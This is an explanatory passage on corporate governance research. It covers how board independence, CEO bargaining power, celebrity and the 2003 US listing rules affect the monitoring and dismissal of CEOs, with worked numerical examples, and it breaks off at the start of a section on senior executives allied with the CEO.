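Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, tested whether boards disregard industry and market shocks when judging CEOs, using 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009. They separated the performance each company shared with its industry from the performance specific to the company. When industry performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled. Poor performance by the whole stock market also raised the probability, but by less. Jenter and Kanaan report that boards filtered out some of this bad luck, but not all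 of it. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found that boards ignored such shocks.

The industry effect is open to doubt because it can disappear when researchers classify departures or measure performance differently. But it persisted when Jenter and Kanaan allowed companies to differ in how strongly they respond to industry conditions.

Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, found a similar result without relying on the forced label. They counted every CEO departure at Fortune 500 companies that stayed independent and listed. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 12.8% of CEOs left these companies each year, and poor returns of three kinds raised the rate:

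- 3.5 percentage points when the company fell behind its industry by 38 percentage points
- 2.1 points when the industry fell behind the market by about 22 points
- 2.9 points when the market's return was 18 points lower

Each of these falls is one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing. A CEO who experienced all three in one year would face a risk of roughly 21%, and more than half of the increase would come from the industry and the market. The market estimate is the least certain because it is based on only eight yearly returns, from a period that included the collapse of technology shares.

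Kaplan and Minton do not regard this as a mistake by boards, because a company in a declining industry may need a different kind of CEO even if the current one did nothing wrong. They also suggest that boards have taken over a task from hostile bidders. In the 1980s, boards replaced CEOs whose companies lagged behind their industries, while hostile takeovers removed CEOs in industries that were struggling as a whole.

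Whichever explanation is right, a strong link between results and departures does not prove that a board judges its CEO well. A board that fired its CEO after every industry slump would have a high turnover-performance sensitivity, but it would often fire CEOs who were not to blame for the poor results.

### The narrower gap in 2025

The link between performance and CEO departures weakened at the largest US companies in 2025. The Conference Board, a business research group, ranked S&P 500 companies by shareholder return and found that the CEO succession rate in the top 75% rose from 7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. In the bottom 25%, the rate fell from 18% to 14%, according to OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025). The gap between the two groups shrank from 11 percentage points to two.

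Each quarter of the index contains about 125 companies, so the fall in the bottom quarter amounts to only about five CEOs and could easily be chance. The rise among better performers is about 19 CEOs and is harder to dismiss. The data run only to early October 2025, so the yearly rates are projections.

These figures also show how much Jenter and Lewellen's method depends on its baseline. If the baseline is the best three quarters of companies instead of the top tenth, their formula gives a performance-induced rate of about 12% for the bottom quarter in 2024 and only 2% in 2025. Boards may have become more tolerant of poor results. Or they may have started to replace CEOs whose results were merely average, which would raise the baseline and keep those extra departures out of the performance-induced rate.

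The Conference Board favours a third explanation, that many of the departures came from planned successions or changes of strategy. The average tenure of departing S&P 500 CEOs rose from seven years to nine, as it would if some long-serving CEOs had put off retirement and then left in the same year.

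## The bargaining model of board independence

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, model how a board monitors a CEO who helps to choose its members. A CEO whose results suggest unusual ability can bargain for directors who will watch less closely, while one with poor results has nothing to bargain with and may lose the job. A board that keeps a struggling CEO may therefore have given up some of its independence years earlier, when results were good.

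### The order of events

Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out the model in six stages:

1. The company has a new CEO. Neither the board nor the CEO knows how able this person will prove in the job, but both know how much ability varies among candidates.
2. The first profits come in. The board updates its estimate of the CEO's ability and may hire a successor.
3. The board and the CEO bargain over pay and over who will fill vacant board seats. If they cannot agree, the board hires a successor and bargains with that person instead.
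4. The new board decides how hard to look for further information. The harder it looks, the more likely it is to obtain another, private signal of the CEO's ability.
5. If the board obtains the signal, it updates its estimate again and has a second chance to dismiss the CEO.
6. The final profits come in. On average they equal the ability of whoever is CEO by then.

The CEO wants to remain in office at the last stage because the job brings power and prestige as well as pay. Directors want higher profits but dislike monitoring. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, lists several reasons. Some directors are employees who would have to judge their own boss, some have better uses for their time, some have personal ties to the CEO, and some avoid making trouble because they hope for seats on other boards.

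Independence in the model means a low distaste for monitoring. A director can satisfy every listing rule on independence and still dislike the work.

### What another signal is worth

Hermalin and Weisbach assume that ability and luck both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so a precise estimate has little uncertainty. If the board's current estimate *m* has precision *τ*, and a new result *s* has precision *η*, then

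new estimate = (*τ* × *m* + *η* × *s*) / (*τ* + *η*)

new precision = *τ* + *η*.

In an illustrative example, ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across candidates, so a successor has an expected ability of 0. Each year's result equals the CEO's ability plus noise with a variance of 4. One unit of ability is worth $100 million in profit.

Suppose a CEO's first four results average +1. Each result has a precision of 0.25, so the precision of the board's estimate rises from 1 to 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and its variance falls to 0.5. The estimate becomes (1 × 0 + 4 × 0.25 × 1) / 2 = 0.5. The board credits the CEO with only half of that average because luck could explain the rest.

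One more signal, as noisy as a year's results, would be useful to the directors only if it might change their decision. The signal would have to be worse than −4 to bring the estimate below 0, and the chance of that is 1.7%.

The value of the signal depends on how far it is likely to move the estimate. The standard deviation of that movement is

*σ* = √(1/*τ* − 1/(*τ* + *η*)) = √(1/2 − 1/2.25) ≈ 0.2357.

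The expected gain from being able to switch to a successor after seeing the signal is

value = *σ* × φ(*m*/*σ*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*σ*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. Here *m*/*σ* is about 2.121, so the value is 0.2357 × 0.04205 − 0.5 × 0.01695 ≈ 0.0014, or about $140,000.

For an untested CEO, the estimate is 0 and the precision is 1. Then *σ* = √(1 − 1/1.25) ≈ 0.4472, and the value is 0.4472 × 0.3989 ≈ 0.178, or $17.8 million.

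| CEO's record | Estimated ability | Variance | Chance that a signal favours replacement | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.178 |
| Four years averaging 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.094 |
| Four years averaging +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.0014 |

After four years of average performance, another signal is about half as valuable to the board because it already knows more about the CEO. After four years of good performance, the signal is far less valuable still, because a bad one would probably not change the board's decision to keep the CEO.

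Directors weigh this value against the effort of monitoring. They choose the probability *p* of obtaining the signal that maximises

*p* × (value of the signal) − *ℓ* × *d*(*p*),

where *d*(*p*) is the effort required, which rises faster and faster as *p* increases, and *ℓ* is the strength of their distaste for it. If *d*(*p*) = *p*²/2 and *ℓ* = 0.3, the board chooses a 59% chance of obtaining the signal for the untested CEO and a 0.5% chance for the successful one. Monitoring can therefore almost stop after a run of success even though the directors have not changed and nobody has made a mistake.

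In the example, there is still a 24% chance that the successful CEO is less able than the average successor. Learning the CEO's true ability would be worth about $10 million, roughly 70 times as much as one more noisy signal. The argument for monitoring less after success therefore applies to routine checks, and is much weaker for an investigation that could reveal the CEO's true ability.

The argument also assumes that a CEO's ability never changes, which fits poorly with Jenter and Lewellen's evidence that boards largely ignore results from four years ago. If ability changes, the board's estimate of it never becomes so precise, and monitoring a long-serving CEO remains useful.

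### When the board prefers a newcomer

An untested CEO has an advantage over an average incumbent because the board can keep the newcomer if they turn out well and dismiss them if they don't. This option is worth more when the board knows less about a CEO. In the example, a board certain to obtain one more signal would replace a four-year CEO whose estimated ability was below about 0.14, even though a successor's expected ability is 0. A board certain to obtain no further signal would keep any CEO whose estimated ability was above 0. Less independent boards therefore accept weaker CEOs even before any bargaining starts.

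This advantage shrinks if changing CEOs is expensive. The bargaining model has no direct replacement cost, but a simpler model in the same 2017 chapter by Hermalin and Weisbach includes one. In that model, if replacing the CEO cost the company $50 million, the value of a signal about the untested CEO would drop from $17.8 million to about $3 million. The board would dismiss that CEO only if its estimate of their ability fell below −0.5.

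### Why boards concede independence before pay

The CEO's bargaining power comes from the board's lack of an equally good alternative, so the CEO can have it without a rival job offer. Hermalin and Weisbach assume Nash bargaining, which means the two sides agree on the terms that maximise the board's gain multiplied by the CEO's gain, each compared with parting ways.

A second example shows why the board gives way on independence first. Suppose another signal about a fairly successful CEO is worth $6 million, and the effort of obtaining it with probability *p* costs the directors the equivalent of $5 million × *p*². Their preferred probability is 60%. Moving to 59% would make them only $500 worse off, because the effort they save almost makes up for the information they lose.

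The CEO gains much more from the same move. If a signal would lead to dismissal 20% of the time and the CEO values keeping the job at $10 million, one percentage point less monitoring is worth $20,000 to the CEO. The company would have to pay $20,000 to provide the same benefit through salary.

Each further concession costs the board more than the last. When the probability of monitoring has fallen to 40%, lowering it by one more percentage point would cost the board about $20,000, as much as the CEO would gain. A star CEO with enough bargaining power to reach this level takes any further gains as pay. A CEO who is only slightly better than a successor gets a smaller reduction in monitoring and no extra pay. To get the full reduction, that CEO would have to pay the company, which the model does not allow.

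Pay should therefore respond to past performance mainly among CEOs with strong records. Hermalin and Weisbach listed this prediction in their 2003 survey and knew of no test of it. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a related model and found that most of the bargaining surplus goes to pay, which suggests that CEOs may gain less from concessions on independence.

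The directors could not credibly promise to monitor less, because they would return to their preferred 60% once the bargaining was over. Changing the board's membership solves this problem. In the example, a board whose distaste for monitoring was 50% stronger would choose 40% on its own.

The deal hurts shareholders more than it hurts the directors. Cutting the probability of monitoring from 60% to 40% lowers expected profits by $1.2 million. Shareholders lose the full amount, but the directors also save effort that they value at $1 million, so their net loss is only $200,000. Shareholders would have done better to pay the CEO an extra $400,000, which is what the reduction in monitoring is worth to the CEO.

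After a CEO performs well, the board can monitor less because it has less to learn about the CEO or because the CEO has bargained for friendlier directors. The drop in monitoring may cost shareholders very little in the first case but a lot in the second. Both can follow good results, so an outsider who sees a board monitor less after several strong years cannot easily tell which reason applies.

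Some evidence on board composition fits the bargaining model. Adams and colleagues describe a study by Boone and coauthors that found boards were less independent where the CEO owned more shares and more independent where outside directors owned more. But a CEO with a large shareholding also has better incentives and may need less monitoring, so the pattern does not prove that CEOs bargained for less independent boards. The model also predicts that board independence declines over a CEO's tenure, but studies of this have found mixed results.

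### Why directors keep quiet

The model treats the board as one decision-maker, a simplification that Hermalin and Weisbach acknowledge in their 2003 survey. In practice, directors can free-ride on each other's monitoring, and a CEO can play one group of them against another.

Even directors who have done the work may stay silent, because a director who criticizes the CEO and turns out to be in the minority may lose their seat (Warther 1998, *Board effectiveness and board dissent*).

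A director who wants to replace the CEO can have a strong financial reason to stay silent. Five more years on a large US board at average pay would earn a director about $1.7 million. Suppose the director also owns $1 million of the company's shares, which would rise by 10% under a better CEO. If the director speaks up and the majority of the board agrees, the CEO is replaced and the director gains $100,000, but if the majority disagrees, the director loses the seat. Assuming that staying silent changes nothing, the director can expect to gain money by speaking up only if the chance that the majority agrees is above about 94%.

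A private doubt rarely gives a director that much confidence, but a run of obviously bad results might, because each director can reasonably assume the others have noticed it too. A board like this would do nothing for a long time and then act suddenly. It would dismiss few CEOs even if none had bargained for friendlier directors.

This calculation leaves out the director's reputation, which could favor either speaking up or staying silent. It also assumes that directors cannot share doubts with each other in private, where doing so is less risky. Regular meetings without the CEO would make silence less likely for the same reason.

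Directors may also have a good reason to wait. In a model by Hirshleifer and Thakor, which Adams and colleagues summarise, an outside bidder may have its own information about the company. So a vigilant board with bad news about its CEO may wait to see whether a takeover bid arrives, and at what price, before making a decision.

### How a weaker board can help shareholders

A CEO who knows how the board will behave can adjust in advance. For this reason, several economists have argued that shareholders sometimes benefit from directors who are slow to challenge the CEO.

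Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the CEO. Directors give better advice when the CEO shares information, but that information also makes it easier for them to intervene.

Suppose sharing information with the board gets the CEO better advice, worth $1 million to the CEO personally, but the CEO would lose $4 million if the board used the information to take over the decision. If a tough board would take over half the time, sharing has an expected cost of $2 million, so the CEO withholds the information. If a friendlier board would take over only 20% of the time, the expected cost is $800,000, so the CEO shares the information and the friendlier board ends up knowing more than the tough one.

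This argument concerns control over strategy more than the CEO's dismissal. It is strongest when directors can give valuable advice but depend on the CEO for the facts. If they can get the facts from auditors or other managers, the CEO's silence matters less and shareholders have less reason to want a friendly board.

In *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures*, Almazan and Suarez (2003) study how the board's power to replace a CEO affects the CEO's effort. Adams and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified model in which the CEO can make a personal sacrifice that improves the company's chances of success. The board can see whether the CEO has made the sacrifice but cannot prove this to a court, so a contract cannot reward it. Later, an opportunity may arise that only a different CEO could exploit. For the company, this opportunity is exactly as good as keeping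 a CEO who made the sacrifice, and better than keeping one who did not.

Suppose the job is worth $10 million to the CEO, the sacrifice costs $1 million, and the opportunity has a 20% chance of arising. A strong board can credibly threaten to switch whenever the opportunity arises, even if the CEO made the sacrifice. It can use the threat to renegotiate the CEO's pay until the job is worth nothing to the CEO. The CEO then expects $8 million without the sacrifice and $7 million with it, and so does not make it.

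A weak board switches only if the alternative is clearly better, so a CEO who has made the sacrifice is safe. The CEO expects $9 million after making the sacrifice and $8 million otherwise, and therefore makes it.

The weak board in this example still dismisses a CEO who is clearly worse than the alternative, and that threat motivates the CEO. If the board could never dismiss anyone, the CEO would expect $10 million without the sacrifice and $9 million with it, so the CEO would not make the sacrifice. The example supports some protection for CEOs who have made the sacrifice, but not complete job security. Almazan and Suarez find that combining some entrenchment with substantial severance pay can be best for the company.

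Adams and colleagues describe a similar model by Laux, in which every board has full bargaining power but some boards are more independent than others. An independent board cannot commit to treating the CEO generously later, so shareholders can again be better off with a less independent one.

Close monitoring may also raise the CEO's pay, because a candidate will want compensation for the risk of dismissal, as Hermalin and Weisbach point out in their 2017 chapter. In the earlier example with a $50 million replacement cost, a signal about an untested CEO is worth about $3 million and leads to dismissal 13% of the time. A candidate who would lose $10 million if dismissed needs about $1.3 million in extra pay, so monitoring is still worthwhile, but one who would lose $30 million needs about $4 million, more than the signal is worth.

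All these arguments identify conditions under which a weaker board would help shareholders, but they do not show that real boards are weak for these reasons. A CEO who bargains for friendlier directors wants to keep the job, and the directors who agree may be saving themselves effort. The resulting board could easily be weaker than shareholders would choose.

### Independent boards and outside hires

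The board's willingness to monitor also affects whom it hires as CEO. Directors usually know less about a candidate from another company than about one of their own executives. Hermalin shows that this uncertainty can favour the outsider, because the board benefits if the outsider turns out to be excellent and can dismiss them if they are poor. This is an advantage only if the board monitors closely enough to find out how good the new CEO is.

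Suppose an internal candidate has an expected ability of 0.30 with a variance of 0.5, an outsider's ability has a variance of 1, and a replacement for either would have an expected ability of 0. The noise in the signal is the same as before. If we ignore the cost of monitoring, a board certain to obtain the signal would accept an outsider with an expected ability as low as about 0.22. The minimum would be about 0.27 for a board with a 50% chance of obtaining the signal, and 0.30 for a board that never monitors.

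More independent boards should therefore hire more outsiders as CEO, and Hermalin cites US and UK studies that found this pattern. The link may also run in the opposite direction, with companies choosing a more vigilant board when they expect to have a CEO they know little about. Hermalin and Weisbach describe supporting evidence from a study by Denis and coauthors of 143 companies spun off from larger ones.

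Hermalin uses the model to connect several long-term trends. As boards became more independent, they monitored more closely, hired more outsiders and dismissed CEOs sooner. CEOs worked harder to appear able and wanted higher pay for the extra effort and weaker job security. Adams and colleagues cite Murphy and Zábojník, who instead attribute the rise in outside hiring and pay to general management skill becoming more valuable relative to knowledge of a particular company. This shift could have happened without any change in how boards monitor.

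If Hermalin is right, comparing dismissal rates can exaggerate how much stricter independent boards are. Part of the difference would arise because they choose less familiar candidates, some of whom were always likely to disappoint.

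## Awards, fame and errors in judging a successful CEO

In the bargaining model, a board credits its CEO with only as much ability as the results justify. Real directors may overestimate a successful CEO's ability, and therefore what the company would lose by replacing that CEO. The CEO would then gain bargaining power without being any more able. Press coverage and awards can lead investors to make the same mistake, which makes it harder to dismiss the CEO even for directors who have started to have doubts.

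### Three errors in judging results

In their 2017 chapter, Hermalin and Weisbach apply three well-known errors of judgement to boards. One is the base-rate fallacy, which means giving too much weight to new evidence and too little to what was already known. Their example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, about 101 test positive and only one of them is ill, so someone who tests positive has just under a 1% chance of being ill. People often guess more than 90%.

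For a board, prior knowledge means knowing how much ability varies among candidates in general. In the earlier example of a CEO whose first four results averaged +1, the correct estimate of ability was 0.5. A board that gave its prior knowledge only a quarter of the proper weight would estimate 0.8. If one unit of ability is worth $100 million, the board would overestimate the CEO's value by $30 million.

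The same board would also overreact to bad results. If the four results averaged −0.8, the correct estimate would be −0.4, but this board's estimate would be −0.64. If changing the CEO cost $50 million, the biased board would dismiss a CEO whom a board that judged correctly would keep. The base-rate fallacy therefore gives successful CEOs more bargaining power but cannot by itself explain why dismissals are rare.

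The hot-hand fallacy is the belief that a run of success makes further success much more likely than it really does. The name comes from basketball, where Gilovich and coauthors reported in 1985 that players were no more likely to score after making their last few shots, although players, coaches and fans were sure they were. Other researchers have since disputed the basketball statistics. Hermalin and Weisbach cite Alter and Oppenheimer, who argue that people greatly exaggerate the effect whether or not a small one exists.

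A board that believes a CEO's ability keeps changing, when it is really fixed, will give too much weight to the latest results. This is one possible reason for Jenter and Lewellen's finding that boards largely ignore results from four years ago.

The fundamental attribution error is giving a person credit or blame for what circumstances caused, such as crediting a CEO for a rise in the company's share price when competitors' shares rose too. Jenter and Kanaan's finding that CEOs lose their jobs after industry slumps may reflect the same error. Hermalin and Weisbach also cite experiments by Weber and coauthors in which people exaggerated a leader's importance to a team's success or failure.

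Comparing a company with its competitors helps to correct the error, but CEOs who expect the comparison may copy their competitors' investments, because standing out is risky.

Much of the evidence for these errors comes from experiments in which students played for small stakes. Directors have far more reason to judge correctly, and Hermalin and Weisbach treat the size of the errors in real boardrooms as an open question.

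### When a biased board helps the company

A CEO who knows how the board forms its opinion will try to influence that opinion, sometimes by working harder and sometimes by boosting short-term results in ways that hurt the company. *Biased monitors* (Hermalin, 2018) studies this problem when boards misjudge the CEO's ability. The 2017 chapter gives two examples of how a bias could help.

A board's error in judging a CEO can strengthen the CEO's incentive to work. Suppose a CEO works for two years, and pay in the second year equals the board's estimate of the CEO's ability. If the board correctly gives the first year's result a weight of one-fifth, an extra $1 million of profit raises the CEO's later pay by only $200,000, so the CEO has too little reason to make the effort. A board with an extreme base-rate fallacy would give the result full weight, and the CEO would gain the full $1 million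 that the effort is worth to the company.

The other example concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports a past decision and overlook evidence against it. Suppose a profitable but risky project is equally likely to raise or lower the CEO's future pay by $1 million. A cautious CEO would turn it down. But a board that wants to believe it chose the right CEO might give a failure only half as much weight. The CEO would then risk losing $500,000 for an equal chance of gaining $1 million, and may accept the project.

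Hermalin and Weisbach call both analyses highly incomplete. A board that discounts failures will also be slow to notice that it has the wrong CEO, and a board that gives full weight to one year's result will dismiss good CEOs who had bad luck.

### Why award winners tend to disappoint

If directors and journalists overrate successful CEOs, those CEOs should later disappoint. But their performance would decline somewhat even if everyone judged them correctly, because exceptional results usually involve good luck that does not last, an effect called regression to the mean.

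Suppose half of 1,000 CEOs are able and succeed in 60% of years, while the other half are mediocre and succeed in 40%. About 140 will succeed in each of the first three years, of whom 108 are able and 32 are mediocre. In the fourth year, this group's success rate will fall from 100% to about 55%, although none of the CEOs has changed.

Now suppose magazines give awards to 70 of the 140, chosen at random, and fame distracts the winners so much that they succeed only 45% of the time. There are three ways to estimate the damage:

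- Comparing the winners with their own past suggests a loss of 55 percentage points.
- Comparing them with the average CEO, who succeeds 50% of the time, suggests a loss of 5 points.
- Comparing them with the 70 equally successful CEOs who won nothing gives the correct answer, about 10 points.

### What happens after a CEO wins an award

In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) made this kind of matched comparison for awards from major national media organizations in the US. They estimated each CEO's probability of winning from the characteristics of the CEO and the company, then paired each winner with the non-winner whose probability was closest at the time of the award. They also checked that the two groups were alike in most other recorded respects.

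After the awards, the winners' companies had lower share returns and worse operating performance than the matched companies. Malmendier and Tate report that the winners' pay still rose, both in absolute terms and relative to that of other top executives at their companies. The winners also spent more time on outside activities, such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, and were more likely to manage earnings, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better.

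These effects were strongest at poorly governed companies. Where shareholders had strong rights, performance did not decline after an award. Malmendier and Tate infer that boards should monitor a CEO more closely after an award, whereas the bargaining model predicts that they will monitor a successful CEO less. Both can hold if the award changes how the CEO behaves. After a long record of success, the board has less to learn about the CEO's ability, but that record is weak evidence of whether the CEO has since become distracted or started to manipulate earnings.

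Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. Journalists may prefer CEOs whose strategies are at their most fashionable, and those companies might have declined even without the award. The results for well-governed companies count somewhat against this explanation, since they should also suffer when a strategy goes out of fashion. But companies with strong shareholder rights may also differ in ways that protect them.

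Even if awards harm the winners' companies, they could benefit shareholders in general by encouraging many CEOs to compete for them. Malmendier and Tate consider the net effect hard to assess.

### The Financial World medals

*The Burden of Celebrity* (Wade, Porac and colleagues, 2006) studied a single contest in more detail, following 278 large US companies from 1992 to 1996. From 1975 to 1996, the magazine *Financial World* asked more than 1,000 CEOs and business analysts each year to rate chief executives on financial results, competitive position, leadership and wider contribution. It awarded one gold medal, 10 to 12 silver and about 175 bronze.

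Investors initially reacted well to the medals. The longer-term result depends on the benchmark, as these average abnormal returns for 186 medals show. An abnormal return is the part of a share-price change that market movements do not explain.

| Days after the announcement | Compared with the company's past relationship to the market | Compared with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +0.49% | +0.69% |
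| 3 to 30 | −1.13% | +0.14% |
| 3 to 90 | −3.36% | +0.70% |
| 3 to 180 | −7.07% | +0.88% |
| 3 to 240 | −8.23% | +2.38% |

None of the longer-term gains in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Medal winners' companies therefore kept pace with the market but did worse than their own history predicted. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, because the left-hand benchmark uses returns from the months before the medal, when many of these companies had probably been doing unusually well.

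Wade and colleagues used yearly returns to test whether regression to the mean explains the decline in returns at companies whose CEOs won medals. A company's return was 8.3 percentage points lower in a year when its CEO won a medal, and the gap grew to 11.2 points when they controlled for the previous year's return. Regression to the mean from one good year therefore does not explain the decline. But judges may have rewarded success over several years, and this test does not fully address that possibility.

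Unlike Malmendier and Tate, Wade and colleagues found no effect on profitability, which they measured as return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital). Their data covered five years, too short a period to test for a more gradual decline.

A medal raised the CEO's pay by about 10% in the same year, and each medal from the previous five years added nearly 5%. But past medals raised pay only if return on equity was positive. When it was negative, medal winners earned less than other CEOs with equally poor results. Only about 11% of the observations had a return on equity below zero, so this penalty was unlikely to affect most winners.

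Graffin, Wade and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of CEO Status Diffusion*, found, using the same contest, that senior managers were paid more when they worked for a high-status CEO. This gives the executives who know the CEO's work best a financial reason not to question the CEO's reputation.

### How fame could make dismissal harder

Hayward, Rindova and Pollock (2004) theorize in *Believing one's own press* that journalists tend to explain a company's actions by its CEO's character. This is an example of the fundamental attribution error, which is giving too much weight to character and too little to circumstances. According to the theory, journalists are most likely to celebrate a CEO whose company acts distinctively and consistently. Butcher reports in *Two Factors That Make Some CEOs Celebrities* that some CEOs seek the attention, while others become famous through luck.

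Celebrated CEOs may come to believe the praise they receive. Hayward says they tend to "see themselves as invincible" (CU Boulder, *Celebrity CEOs Might Be Hazardous to Firms' Health, Says CU-Boulder Professor*, 2004). Wade and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hayward and Hambrick that supports this. CEOs who had recently received media praise paid higher premiums for acquisitions, and their shareholders lost more on the deals.

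*Set up for a Fall*, by Park, Westphal and Stern, cites evidence that managers and directors who want to please a CEO overstate how highly they regard the CEO's judgement and leadership. A director who hears only praise from colleagues may take it as independent confirmation when much of it is flattery.

Fame can also make it harder for a CEO to change course. Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues (2018), in *The shackles of ceo celebrity*, argue that CEOs become famous in a particular role, such as creator, transformer, rebel or savior, and then feel bound to keep playing it. If they are right, a board that needs a different strategy may have to replace the CEO when he or she is hardest to remove.

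Dismissing a famous CEO can hurt directors, partly because investors may not share their doubts. Suppose the directors have learned that a successor would earn the company $20 million a year more than the CEO, but investors still believe the CEO is worth $30 million a year more than any successor. If the board dismisses the CEO, the share price falls at once. The directors lose money on their own shares and face public criticism, and they may need years of good results to show they were right. Directors who expect this may wait until the company's problems are obvious to everyone.

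There is little direct evidence that fame protects CEOs from dismissal. An article from the company Convene reports that Lovelace and his coauthors cite earlier research in which CEOs who got a lot of media attention were less likely to be fired. But famous CEOs usually have better records, which would protect them anyway, so a fair test would compare them with equally successful but less famous CEOs. The pay penalty that Wade and colleagues found suggests that boards do hold celebrated CEOs responsible for losses, at least by paying them less.

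## Who chooses directors and how close they are to the CEO

A CEO who helps choose directors can influence the board's judgement years before anyone proposes a dismissal. Many US companies let their CEOs do this openly until 2003, when the main stock exchanges adopted rules that put independent directors in charge of nominations. Those rules define independence by employment, financial and family ties, so a CEO's friends can still qualify.

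### CEOs on the nominating committee

The worry that managers pick their own overseers dates back to at least 1932, when Berle and Means wrote that managers could "virtually dictate their own successors" because they appointed the committee that cast absent shareholders' votes (quoted in Guo and Masulis, 2019, *Board Structure and Monitoring*).

By the 1990s, many boards had a nominating committee to propose new directors, but the CEO could sit on it. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) studied 766 appointments of outside directors in the mid-1990s at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. They treated the CEO as involved in the selection if the CEO sat on the nominating committee or the board had no such committee.

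Companies whose CEO was involved in choosing directors appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who are not employees but have a conflict of interest, such as a partner in a law firm that works for the company. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably than at companies whose CEO was not involved. In a 1998 version of the paper, Shivdasani and Yermack also reported that independent directors chosen with the CEO's involvement were more likely to sit on many other boards.

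The share-price reactions suggest that investors expected weaker monitoring from these directors, but they don't show whether investors feared loyalty to the CEO or just a lack of time. The reactions may also reflect the kind of company that gives its CEO such a role. For example, a dominant founder might both sit on the nominating committee and deter strong candidates.

Shivdasani and Yermack noticed that companies had begun to remove CEOs from the process of choosing directors. But in 2001, 69% of the 1,231 companies that Guo and Masulis studied still lacked a fully independent nominating committee, while only 25% lacked a majority of independent directors. Nearly all of that 25% also lacked a fully independent nominating committee, so about 45% of the companies had a mostly independent board but no fully independent committee to choose its members.

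### The 2003 listing rules

Accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act required listed companies to have an independent audit committee but did not require the rest of the board to be independent. On 4 November 2003, the SEC approved wider independence rules from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq. Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, and no later than 31 October 2004, according to Mondaq's *Using Categorical Standards to Determine Director Independence*. Companies with staggered director terms had until the end of 2005.

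Both exchanges require a majority of independent directors and regular meetings without management. Neither counts a director as independent if, in the past three years, the director worked for the company or a close relative was one of its executive officers. The exchanges differ on who may choose nominees and on how much money may pass between a director and the company.

| Rule in 2003 | NYSE | Nasdaq |
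|---|---|---|
| Who chooses or recommends nominees | A committee of independent directors only | The same kind of committee, or a majority of the independent directors |
| Exceptions for committee members | None | One outside director who is not independent, for up to two years, in exceptional circumstances |
| Yearly payments to the director that rule out independence, apart from board fees | More than $100,000 | More than $60,000 |
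| Yearly business with the director's own firm that rules out independence | More than $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater | More than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |

Both exchanges later raised the limit on direct payments to $120,000.

A director who passes these tests still needs the board's approval to count as independent. The Federal Register (2004) describes the NYSE's "bright line tests" as conditions for eligibility, and the board must also find that the director has no material relationship with the company. The board of a Nasdaq company must similarly conclude that no relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgement. Under either standard, a board could decide that a close friendship with the CEO disqualifies a director. But neither exchange requires it to, and the directors who decide may have similar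 friendships themselves.

Controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes, are exempt from the requirement that a majority of directors be independent and from the rules on nominating and pay committees. Their controlling shareholder can already replace the directors and, through them, the CEO. That power does little to protect other shareholders if the controlling shareholder is the CEO.

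### Dismissals after the rules

Earlier studies found that more independent boards were quicker to dismiss CEOs after poor results, but this did not prove that independence made boards stricter. Independent directors who care about their reputations might choose to join boards that are already strict, which would produce the same pattern. The 2003 rules offered a better test because they forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied.

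For each rule, Guo and Masulis matched companies that did not meet it in 2001 with similar companies in the same industry that already did. They used data from 1996 to 2009 to compare how the link between performance and forced turnover changed in each group.

In their example, a company's yearly share return drops from 23 percentage points above the market to 20 points below it. Before the rules, such a drop raised the CEO's chance of dismissal by 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. After the rules, the effect grew by 2.4 points more at these companies than at those that already complied. At companies without an independent nominating committee, the effect was 1.7 points before the rules and grew by 2 points more than at companies that already complied.

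These increases are large relative to the companies' starting dismissal rates but small in absolute terms. Among 100 companies with such a drop, an increase of 2.4 percentage points means two or three more dismissals a year.

Several details suggest that the rules caused the change. The change was greater at companies that had been further from an independent majority, and at those where the CEO had sat on the nominating committee. Companies that already had an independent majority also became stricter when they had to make the nominating committee independent. Making the audit or pay committee independent had no significant effect, although companies that did so should also have become stricter if the cause had been general pressure after the scandals.

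Knyazeva and coauthors, whom Guo and Masulis cite, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They relied on the fact that companies can recruit independent directors more easily in areas with many more potential directors. Their study left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit from further away.

It is unclear whether boards removed more underperforming CEOs or just removed them more openly. Guo and Masulis identify dismissals with Parrino's method, which misses those that look like retirements. If independent boards are more willing to announce dismissals, the measured link between poor performance and dismissal will strengthen even if the same CEOs leave. Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, counted CEO changes of every kind and found that the rules had no significant effect on their frequency. Both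 results could be right, because a board can become more responsive to performance without replacing more CEOs overall, but some of the measured change may only reflect more open dismissals.

### Allies among the senior executives

Kim and Lu mainly asked whether CEOs who had to accept a more independent board looked for support elsewhere. For each of 1,035 companies between 1996 and 2006, they measured what share of the four highest-paid executives below the CEO had reached that level during the CEO's tenure.

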